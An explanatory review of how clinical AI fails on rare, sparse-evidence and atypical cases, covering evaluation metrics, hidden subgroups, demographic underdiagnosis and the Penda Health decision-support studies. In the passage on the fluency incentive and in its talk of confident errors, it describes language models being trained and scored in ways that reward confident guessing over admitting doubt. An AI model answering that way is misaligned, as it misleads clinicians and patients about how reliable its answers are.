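# How clinical AI fails on rare, poorly evidenced and unusual cases

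## What average accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses patterns in past data to help with medical decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, or which disease might explain a set of symptoms. Researchers commonly judge it by its average accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. This measure is easy to compute and makes systems easy to rank, but it counts every case equally. A mislabelled harmless rash therefore lowers the score as much as a missed heart attack, and a disease found in one patient in ten thousand has almost no effect on it. Much of the dispute over the safety of clinical AI concerns cases that barely change the average.

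### Two kinds of system

Classifiers and risk scores take in data about a patient and return a label or a number. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several types that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed onto the market: programs that highlight possible nodules on a chest X-ray, pick out abnormal lesions during an endoscopy, or move urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. The FDA approved a related device, a semi-automated reader of cervical smears, in 1995.

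Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their answers in sentences by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, traces their factual errors partly to this design, because the models are trained to produce likely text, not verified facts. A language model can name any disease. It can also abstain, which here means declining to answer, asking for more information or referring the case to a person. Clinicians worry most about confident errors, which are wrong answers that show no sign of doubt or that the model gives consistently when someone asks the question again.

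### The basic measures

Most of the common performance measures come from counting a classifier's right and wrong calls. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate them with ADNEX, a risk score that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Researchers built ADNEX on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012 and later tested it on 894 other women, of whom 434 had cancer. At a 10% risk cut-off, the model classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer, and 316 as low risk, of whom 20 had cancer.

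Accuracy is the share of all these calls that were right, here 414 plus 296 out of 894, or 79%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system clears, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Of the 184 errors, 164 were false alarms, which clinicians accept when they choose a low cut-off so that they miss few cancers.

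AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated risk score assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, since 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then seem safe.

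Specialists disagree about how far to trust AUROC when a disease is rare. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a framework for hospitals that want to predict lung problems around surgery, calls it insufficient on its own for rare outcomes, partly because it doesn't show how many alarms will be false. Van Calster and colleagues reject the stronger charge that AUROC misleads. They argue that it measures ranking and that nobody should expect it to reflect the consequences of a mistake. The two positions differ little in practice, because Van Calster and colleagues also hold that no AUROC value can establish that a model is useful.

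### How exam benchmarks produce a score

The most familiar test for language models is a medical exam. A program gives the model multiple-choice questions, extracts its answers, compares them with the key and reports the share correct. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models this way in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no Claude or Gemini model. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models scored from 67.5% to 94.7%, compared with a human passing mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%.

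Even a program with no medical knowledge can score well above zero on a multiple-choice test. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) used 2,816 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, each with four options and one right answer. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, and a program that always answered A would score 33.7%, because A is the right answer more often than the other letters.

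The options also help a model that has some relevant knowledge. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, mark the free-text answers, mean accuracy across twelve of the models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on the same questions. Part of that fall may come from questions that make sense only with their options, so 50.9% doesn't estimate accuracy with real patients either. The fall still shows that a score near 90% on the exam depends heavily on answer options, which clinicians don't have when they see a patient. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that under the usual marking, abstaining typically earns the same zero as a wrong answer.

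Average accuracy also depends on which cases the tests include. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) sorted 56 medical benchmarks by disease area. Sixteen covered disorders of muscles, joints and connective tissue, and fifteen covered skin conditions, but the benchmarks neglected other areas, including conditions that send many people to outpatient clinics.

### Rare cases and severe errors

People who worry about averages often speak of the "tail", the small share of cases in which a system's errors are rare, severe or both. Rarity and severity need separate treatment, because a case is rare when few patients resemble it, while the severity of an error depends on what happens next. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly harm the patient or seriously delay care if someone acted on it.

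Common cases regularly produce high-risk errors. Almost half of the women in the ADNEX data had cancer, so malignant tumours were common there, yet each of the 20 women whom the model wrongly put at low risk could have received too limited an operation. Answering patients' messages is also everyday work, and AHRQ cites a finding that 7.1% of AI-drafted replies posed a severe risk of harm. Conversely, a system might misidentify a rare, benign skin mark without harming the patient.

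Giant cell myocarditis, for example, has both properties. It is a rare inflammation of the heart muscle that causes sudden heart failure and dangerous heart rhythms, and delays of minutes matter. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) argues that a system tuned to the average heart attack will do well on heart attacks but fail on this disease. The paper offers the case as an illustration and gives no measured failure rate for it.

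Each rare disease affects few people, but *MIMIC-RD* (2026) puts the share of Americans with any rare disease at about 1 in 10. A system's measured performance can also change a lot depending on whether each patient or each disease counts equally. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight open-weight language models, small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, on 2,000 patient records. Counted by patient, the models ranked the right diagnosis first in roughly 40% of less-rare cases and at most 4.6% of ultra-rare ones. The gap shrank to between twofold and sixfold when the researchers gave each disease equal weight.

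A hidden subgroup is an unlabelled set of cases within a labelled category on which a system does much worse than its overall score suggests. An example is one unusual variant among slides that are all labelled "breast cancer". *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) reports that such differences in performance can exceed 20%. They are most likely in small subsets, but poor labels or faint visual signs can also cause them in larger ones.

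### Sparse evidence and atypical inputs

A system can fail on a patient because the record contains too little information or because the record is unusual. Evidence is sparse when there is too little information about the patient, or too little medical research, to support a definite answer. For example, a child's record might list only seizures and short stature. Both findings are familiar to any paediatrician, and many diseases could explain them. Jiang and colleagues used records of this general form, in which a system must match a list of findings against thousands of candidate diseases. With only two findings, the sensible response is to ask for more, and a system that confidently names one disease has made a mistake even if the diagnosis turns out to be right.

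An atypical input is a case or file unlike most of those used to train or test the system, such as a rare disease or an altered question. Azhir and colleagues describe a healthy 23-year-old who took a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne and developed acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a sudden and often fatal failure of the lungs. Her full file recorded very low oxygen, shadows across both lungs, sterile blood cultures and negative autoimmune tests, and her doctors came to suspect a very rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. Its training examples of ARDS came largely from infection and trauma, where inflammatory markers rise and cultures turn positive, and Azhir and colleagues attribute the missed alert to this. One case cannot prove the cause or show how often such failures happen. Still, another blood test seems unlikely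 to have helped, because the system was trained largely on ARDS with different causes and signs.

In practice, rarity and poor evidence overlap, since the rarest diseases tend to have the least research behind them. But asking for more information helps only when the patient's record is incomplete.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them have a dangerous condition. Two systems each decide whether a patient has it. System A correctly classifies 97% of the patients without the condition and 40% of those with it. For System B, the figures are 95% and 90%. The last column shows a program that answers "no" for every patient.

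| | System A | System B | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right among the 9,900 without the condition | 9,603 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Right among the 100 with the condition | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 96.4% | about 95.0% | 99.0% |
| False alarms | 297 | 495 | 0 |
| Dangerous cases missed | 60 | 10 | 100 |

A has the higher average accuracy but misses six times as many dangerous cases as B. The 100 patients make up 1% of the total, so B's lead of 50 percentage points among them adds only half a point to its average, while A's lead of 2 points among everyone else adds almost 2. The program that always answers "no" has a higher average than either, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns against this combination of high accuracy and no clinical value.

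The ranking depends on the mix of patients as much as on the systems. If the condition affected more than about 3.8% of patients, B would have the higher average accuracy. If testers filled half the test set with dangerous cases, B would score 92.5% and A 68.5%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change with the proportion of diseased cases, which is why Petrick and colleagues can allow test sets with extra diseased cases, provided that the added cases are otherwise like those in the clinic's population.

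Tests often need extra rare cases, because performance on rare cases is hard to measure with small numbers. With 10,000 patients, chance moves average accuracy by less than half a percentage point either way. But A's 40% sensitivity was measured on only 100 people, so its true sensitivity could easily be 31% or 49%. In a test of 1,000 patients, only about ten would have the condition, and the difference between the systems would amount to about five people.

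*RareLens* (2026) shows a similar pattern with real cases. It reports a trial in which the developers of a language-model system for rare diseases compared it with 23 practising physicians, on 371 patients with a rare disease and 916 without. In deciding whether to raise an alert, the system alone, the physicians alone and the physicians with its help all had an overall accuracy between 76.4% and 82.9%. But the system flagged 78.4% of the rare cases, while the unaided physicians, here in the position of system A, flagged 36.9%. The overall figures barely reflected this difference, even though rare diseases made up 29% of the test cases, far more than in an ordinary clinic.

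B finds 50 more dangerous cases than the other system but raises 198 more false alarms, so which one a hospital should buy depends on how serious each kind of error is. There are three main views on how to judge such systems. Azhir and colleagues argue that performance on rare and dangerous cases should decide, with a weight far beyond those patients' share of the population. A second view, which draws on measures of clinical utility like those that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, is that overall benefit should decide, meaning the good a system does across all patients minus the harm of its errors. The third view, which Kalai and colleagues have set out for language models in general, is that scoring and training teach systems to guess confidently. They do this through a fluency incentive, which is any reward in training, testing or product choice for a complete, assured answer over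 an admission of doubt.

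## The view that rare and dangerous cases should decide

Azhir and colleagues define the "average patient fallacy" as a bias toward typical patients that makes a system worse at recognising rare but critical illness. They open with the acne patient whose drug reaction the hospital's early-warning system missed. Her doctors had to consider a lung transplant and a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. They stress that overlooking such cases often does the most severe harm.

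Their argument is partly ethical. Machine learning, as they describe it, aims for better results overall even if a few patients do worse, whereas doctors owe every patient the best possible care, however uncommon the illness. They add that doctors can learn a great deal from rare patients. Mutations in the EGFR gene occur in 10–15% of non-small-cell lung cancers in Western populations. Nearly 70% of patients with those mutations respond to drugs that target the mutations, compared with 10% of unselected patients, and a model fitted to all lung cancers would dilute that signal. However, the paper reports no experiments, so its claim that training itself produces the bias rests on mathematics.

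### How training treats rare patients

To train a classifier, developers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the average loss over the training patients is as small as possible. If a share π of the patients have a rare condition and the others a common one, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − π) × average loss among common patients + π × average loss among rare patients.

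When the rare patients' share, π, is 1%, the common patients carry 99 times the weight of the rare ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters using a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Each group contributes its average gradient multiplied by its share of the patients. Azhir and colleagues state, without proof, that the rare group's contribution can never exceed π/(1 − π) times the common group's, or 1/99 in this case.

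That inequality holds only if the rare group's average gradient is no larger than the common group's. This is plausible early in training, when the model is about equally wrong about everyone. As the model improves on common patients, their gradient shrinks. When the average loss reaches its minimum, no small change can lower it further, so the total gradient is zero. The two groups' contributions are then equal in size and cancel, and the inequality fails unless both are zero. With π at 1%, the rare group's average gradient at that point is 99 times as large as the common group's. If developers stop training early or penalise complicated models, the contributions won't cancel exactly, but there is still no general proof of the inequality.

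A toy model shows which parts of the argument hold. Suppose the model has a single parameter, whose best value is 0 for common patients and 1 for rare ones, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. With 1% rare patients (π = 0.01), the average loss is lowest at 0.01. The two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel there, but the loss is 0.0001 among common patients and 0.98 among rare ones. Moving the parameter closer to 1 would raise the total loss among common patients by more than it lowered the total among rare ones. Azhir and colleagues also claim that a trained model approaches the best solution for common patients as π shrinks, which is true of this model.

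The claim fails if the model has a second parameter that applies only to rare patients. One parameter can then be 0 and the other 1, which makes the loss zero in both groups however small π is. So rarity does damage when the model has too few parameters to treat the two groups differently, or when nothing in a patient's record shows which group they belong to.

Rare conditions also provide few training examples, which is probably a larger obstacle than limited capacity for modern neural networks, since these have millions of parameters. Among 10,000 training patients, a 1% condition provides 100 examples, and an average estimated from 100 people has about ten times the random error of one estimated from 9,900. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 provides about one example. Scarce examples may explain the acne patient's case, since her sterile blood cultures did set her apart from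 patients with infections. Limited capacity and scarce examples both favour the common case, but neither is the inherent consequence of the formalism that Azhir and colleagues describe. Developers can reduce both with larger models or more data.

### Training for rare cases

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* that standard training treats all errors alike, although they differ greatly in clinical importance. The simplest correction is reweighting, in which developers multiply the loss for chosen patients so that mistakes on them count more.

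Resampling has a similar effect. *Multimodal Fusion of Echocardiogram Images and Electronic Medical Records*, a study of heart disease screening at one Chinese hospital, randomly dropped patients without heart disease from the training data until there were three for each patient with it, but kept the natural proportions in the test data. This method is easy to apply but discards information about the variety of patients without the disease. It also makes the disease look more common than it is, so the model's raw probabilities tend to be too high unless they are corrected.

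Focal loss changes the weights automatically. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the ordinary loss is −log(*p*), and focal loss multiplies it by (1 − *p*)^γ and a class weight. With γ = 2 and equal class weights, a patient for whom *p* is 0.1 counts about 1,770 times as much as one for whom it is 0.9, compared with about 22 times under the ordinary loss, so training concentrates on patients whom the model gets wrong. Azhir and colleagues accept that this helps with moderate imbalance but argue that the bias remains when a condition affects far fewer than 1% of patients. Focal loss also cannot distinguish a rare disease from a mislabelled common one, since both look difficult.

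Worst-group optimisation takes this view furthest, minimising the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst, regardless of how many patients belong to it. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the standard method is GroupDRO, which requires a group label for each training patient. Two variants reduce the need for these labels. JTT gives extra weight to examples that an initial model handles poorly, and DFR retrains only the last layer of the network. The toy model shows the drawbacks of each approach.

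| Training rule | Parameter | Loss, common patients | Loss, rare patients | Average loss, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient counts equally | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| Each rare patient counts tenfold | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.82 | 0.017 |
| Only the worst group counts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Giving rare patients ten times the weight barely helps them. Worst-group training cuts their loss by three quarters but raises the average loss about 25-fold. Azhir and colleagues warn of this outcome, which they call a "reverse" average patient fallacy, and say worst-case methods may be too conservative for clinical use. They propose instead to minimise the common patients' loss plus λ times the rare patients' loss, while keeping performance on common patients above an agreed floor.

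The floor matters a great deal. If the two losses are group averages, λ = 1 already gives the same result in the toy model as worst-group training. Azhir and colleagues mention λ = 10 as a possible choice for giant cell myocarditis. Without the floor, that would move the toy model's parameter to 0.91 and leave the common patients with a loss of 0.83.

Azhir and colleagues call the choice of λ political. They would give it to committees of clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists, who would record their reasons and revisit them. Anyone who wanted λ near zero would have to justify it. They also accept that population averages should guide vaccination programmes, emergency triage and the rationing of care in a pandemic.

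They are less clear about whether rarity itself deserves weight. Their "rarity index" divides a clinical utility score by the condition's prevalence, and they flag anything above 100 for monitoring. They give no scale for the score, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would be flagged at any score above 0.01, so an equally rare but harmless skin mark could qualify. Their formula for weighting individual patients leaves out prevalence and adds up mortality risk, value for discovery and an adjustment for equity. This formula is easier to defend, because a death from a common disease is no less serious than a death from a rare one. It also brings them closer to those who judge a system by its overall benefit, since both would then count harm.

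### Measuring the gap

Azhir and colleagues propose two measures that a hospital could use without retraining anything. The rare-case performance gap is sensitivity or AUROC on common cases minus the same measure on rare ones. The rare-case calibration error is the average distance, among rare cases, between the system's stated confidence and the share of answers it gets right. If a system reports 90% confidence in 100 rare cases and is right in 60, the error is 30 percentage points.

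Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the figures needed to compute a performance gap in mammography in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*. They trained a neural network, ResNet152V2, to separate normal patches of mammograms from patches that radiologists had marked as suspicious. The images came from four hospitals of one institution and dated from 2013 to 2020. The network classified 92.6% of 13,390 test patches correctly and found 92.7% of the 6,142 suspicious ones.

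The network did worse on architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled inward and thin straight lines may radiate through it. It found 81.0% of the 413 suspicious patches with this sign. For the other suspicious patches, the share works out to about 93.5%, so the rare-case performance gap is about 12.5 percentage points. Patches with architectural distortion made up 7% of the suspicious patches but about one in six of those the network missed.

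The difference remained when Woo and colleagues adjusted for age, race, breast density and other features of the image. The odds of a miss were about 2.6 times as high with architectural distortion. Their abstract gives a risk ratio of 1.037, which would mean a 4% increase in risk. That is inconsistent with the miss rates in their results, which were 19.0% with architectural distortion and 7.3% overall.

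A missed patch with architectural distortion is seldom a missed cancer, since only 19 of the 579 such patches in the test came from cancers. The network found 93.8% of all suspicious patches that proved cancerous, about the same as its overall rate. The study therefore shows a gap in finding a suspicious sign, but not that more cancers went undetected. Woo and colleagues tested image patches rather than a finished product that reads whole mammograms.

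The calibration error is harder to measure, because it requires sorting an already small group by confidence. Suppose there are ten rare cases at each confidence level. At the 50% level, a perfectly calibrated system would show an average error of about 12 points by chance alone, and these errors don't cancel out because the formula ignores their sign. A hospital that reported the figure without a margin of error could mistake a well-calibrated system for an overconfident one.

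### Subgroups inside medical images

Developers can compute a performance gap only for groups they know about. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) give the standard account of unknown groups in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a network trained to recognise 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and can collapse it. A radiologist who looked through the network's mistakes noticed that the missed cases often had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

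The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains appeared in 80% of the cases, so the network could score well partly by detecting the drains. Patients without a drain still need help, because a pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated.

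Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects about four misses, although the difference was statistically significant.

Their other results are evidence against rarity being the main cause. On a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a network had an overall AUROC of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal implants, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the most common abnormality at 43%. Joint degeneration is harder to see than metal, and the original labels often missed it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list four causes of such gaps: few examples, poor labels, faint visual signs and misleading correlations such as the chest drain.

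A skin-lesion classifier in *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 study of compact image networks, follows the same pattern, though its groups are labelled. It scored 81% on about 10,000 skin images, two thirds of them ordinary moles. It recognised 95.6% of the moles but only 45.2% of the 1,113 melanomas. It recognised 84.5% of the vascular lesions, although there were only 142 images of them. It did worst on dermatofibroma, a benign growth, recognising 15.7% of cases. Ranking problems by rarity alone would put dermatofibroma ahead of melanoma.

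The networks that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested are too old to indicate the error rates of products on sale in 2026, but coarse labels are still in use. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, lists hidden subgroups among the main weaknesses and notes that the failures often emerge only when auditors split the results by tumour grade, treatment or scanner. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging from October 2026, describes a similar problem with uncommon skin diseases and darker skin. It also describes a study in which extra training on suitable images narrowed the gap.

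Pooled results can also conceal how a system works. Makino and colleagues blurred 720 mammography exams to different degrees and gave them to ten radiologists and five neural networks. Blurring made both worse at detecting microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). It impaired only the networks on soft-tissue lesions, because they had relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not use. This difference between radiologists and networks disappeared when the researchers analysed all lesions together.

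### Who goes undiagnosed on chest X-rays

Clinical AI also performs badly for some large groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They counted how often each network labelled an ill patient "no finding". In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured through Medicaid, the US programme for those on low incomes. It was often more common still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Women made up 48% of the images in that collection, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain their higher error rate.

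The pattern did not hold in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the figure for the over-80s comes from very few images. The labels are another weakness, because software extracted them from doctors' reports and they may repeat the doctors' biases.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks were biased toward calling these patients healthy, not just less accurate. But a single cut-off can produce the same pattern when groups differ in how often they are ill, and the youngest patients in these data were ill much less often. Separate cut-offs for each group could equalise the error rates, though Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see serious flaws in that remedy because estimates for small groups are unreliable and racial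 categories have no clear boundaries.

In a later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists. CheXzero is a newer kind of model that learned from X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels. On 666 images from the CheXpert collection, it was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.94 for fluid around the lungs. But the share of missed disease differed more between groups for CheXzero than for the radiologists. In Spanish data, 31 of 48 findings had a gap of more than five percentage points between women and men. Some of the largest gaps come from findings with only 100 to 160 images, so their exact size is uncertain.

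Both X-ray studies tested research models, so they cannot establish how a particular commercial device performs. A developer's own fairness test may not establish this either. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models chosen for fairness on development data may not stay fair at a new site.

### How software finds subgroups nobody named

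A radiologist noticed the chest drain pattern by chance. Experts can instead list the important subgroups in advance and label each test image, but this takes many hours and misses any group they fail to think of, so several research teams have automated part of the search.

For images, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple form of clustering. They recorded the numbers that the network computed just before its final answer for every test image with the same label. They then used the k-means algorithm to group images with similar numbers into two to five clusters. From these, they selected one cluster with a high error rate and one with a low error rate for an expert to inspect. In the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so an expert would quickly have seen the difference. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where metal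 implants were about equally common in both clusters.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training tends to make networks less sensitive to variation unrelated to the diagnosis, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If such a difference causes errors, the network's internal numbers may retain too little information about it for clustering to detect.

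Hospital records allow a more direct search, because they already describe each patient in words and codes. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, tested a method called AFISP on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They built the model themselves in the style of one already in use, and evaluated it on 60,998 hospital stays between 2016 and 2021. The search ran as follows:

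1. The researchers chose 91 features that could define a subgroup, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and how the patient was admitted.
2. The software estimated how large the model's error would be for patients with given features, and picked out the patients with the worst expected results. It repeated this for subsets of different sizes. The AUROC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%.
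3. The researchers set a minimum AUROC of 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and found that the worst 10% of patients fell below it.
4. A second program searched for short rules, with at most three features each, that separated this worst tenth from everyone else. "Sepsis and anaemia" is one such rule.
5. Statistical tests removed rules whose poor results could be due to chance or whose effect was small.

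Thirteen subgroups remained. The model did worst on 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Nine subgroups were defined by a combination of features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. Many of the thirteen overlapped, and eight involved closely related lung conditions. The model may also have scored lower on these subgroups partly because it is harder to rank patients who are all seriously ill than to tell them from patients who are mostly well.

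Subbaswamy and colleagues compared AFISP with SliceFinder, a program that checks every combination of up to two features. SliceFinder examined 34,716 combinations and returned 748 poorly performing groups, including all thirteen. In simulated data with one planted subgroup, SliceFinder found it 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Exhaustive search becomes very slow as the number of features grows, and someone has to read hundreds of overlapping results.

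When the researchers added training patients from the worst-performing subgroup without changing the rest of the training data, the AUROC rose both in that subgroup and across all patients. In this case, helping the rare group did not require making the model worse for everyone else. This fits the earlier mathematics, in which a shortage of examples can harm rare patients even when the model is able to serve both groups.

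This kind of search cannot find a group that is missing from the test data, and it works poorly for very small ones. The smallest subgroup that AFISP reported had 306 patients. Homeyer and colleagues advise that each subgroup in a pathology test set be large enough for a statistically meaningful result, which is hard to achieve for a disease that a hospital treats once a year. An audit of this type would not have revealed the early-warning system's weakness on the acne patient's drug reaction. In a summary on their laboratory's website, Azhir and colleagues propose that, for such patients, systems flag anyone who does not resemble the training data and abstain when they cannot answer reliably.

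## The view that overall benefit should decide

A hospital could instead judge a system by whether its patients as a whole would be better off with it than without it. On this view, a failure matters in proportion to the harm it does, however unusual the patient. One argument for this view is that clinicians also make rare, severe errors, so a flawed system may still be safer than ordinary care. Another is that many patients who might benefit from such a system have no doctor within reach. A third is that better models tend to improve on most kinds of case at once, so overall progress should also help patients with rare conditions or unusual cases.

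### Expected harm

This view compares systems by their expected harm. To calculate it, one multiplies the frequency of each type of error by its severity and adds up the results:

expected harm = sum over all error types of (frequency × severity)

In the earlier worked example of 10,000 patients, System A raised 297 false alarms and missed 60 dangerous cases, while System B raised 495 and missed 10. If a false alarm has a severity of 1 and a missed case a severity of *r*, A's expected harm is 297 + 60*r* and B's is 495 + 10*r*. B raises 198 more false alarms but misses 50 fewer dangerous cases, so it does less harm than A only if a missed case is more than about four times (198/50) as bad as a false alarm.

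| Severity of a missed case (false alarm = 1) | System A | System B | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 357 | 505 | 100 |
| 4 | 537 | 535 | 400 |
| 6 | 657 | 555 | 600 |
| 10 | 897 | 595 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 6,297 | 1,495 | 10,000 |

Average accuracy treats every error as equally bad, as the first row does, so A scores higher on it. Judging by overall benefit, unlike judging by accuracy, requires severity weights, which someone has to choose. The approach of Azhir and colleagues also needs such weights.

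The last column shows why a hospital must also compare both systems with having neither. When a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, A and B do almost equal harm, but a program that answers "no" for everyone does less than either. B does the least harm of the three when a missed case is more than 5.5 times as bad, and A never does. In a real clinic, doctors would also find some of the dangerous cases unaided, so a system would have to do more than beat the program that always answers "no".

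Existing practice gives some idea of how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. A doctor who is just willing to act on a 10% risk, the cut-off in the ADNEX example, accepts nine false alarms for each case caught. The doctor is therefore treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, a weighting that would favour B. But false alarms range from a repeat blood test to an unnecessary operation, so no single ratio suits every condition.

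The break-even ratio also depends on how common the condition is. If A and B keep the same sensitivity and specificity, B is preferable for a condition affecting one patient in 1,000 only if a missed case is at least about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. For a condition affecting one in 10,000, it must be about 400 times as bad, because B raises about as many extra false alarms but has fewer dangerous cases to catch. This higher threshold for rarer conditions is the main disagreement with Azhir and colleagues, who would give rare patients extra weight.

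### Errors that clinicians make

Some of the most detailed evidence on clinicians' errors comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship, and then diagnose and prescribe independently. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records, including the notes clinicians wrote before asking a language model for advice.

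The reviewers had safety concerns about the original notes in 547 records, or 37%. In 137 records, or 9%, they judged the potential harm severe or life-threatening. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines and a missing critical alternative diagnosis. These figures count records with potential risks, not injured patients. The reviewers considered harm certain in only 42 records. Clinicians may also have asked for advice mainly on difficult cases, which would make the rate higher than in ordinary visits.

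*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline without that problem, because its sample consists of visits by Penda clinicians who had no access to the tool. Its results imply that these clinicians made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. These figures include less serious mistakes, such as failing to record anaemia in someone who came about a cough. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on diagnostic errors was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

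The 9% figure is therefore the more useful baseline for serious risk, but it covers treatment as well as diagnosis and comes from one network of primary care clinics, so it cannot be used as the error rate for hospital specialists. Fully trained doctors also miss many unusual cases. In the *RareLens* trial, unaided physicians failed to flag 63% of patients with rare diseases. A system that missed half of them would look dangerous on its own but would miss fewer than those physicians did.

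### Places with few doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. For someone with no access to a doctor, a system should be judged against no advice, or advice from a less trained clinician without specialist support, rather than against a good hospital.

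But the same paper reports that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Many of them needed better care. Penda's tool addresses this by checking the work of a clinician, who makes every final decision. Results from its clinics can't show whether a language model would be safe for a patient without a clinician, since nobody would be there to examine the patient or reject bad advice.

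### Evidence from Penda's clinics

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a patient's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Three studies have examined the tool, all using versions of GPT-4o, which is much older than the leading models of late 2026.

The safety study reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%. They rated 37 of these, or 2.5% of all responses, as major safety concerns and the rest as minor. The most common faults, unsuitable medicines and missing diagnoses, were also the most common in the clinicians' own notes. A later audit found that many of the major concerns were matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had contributed ten of them.

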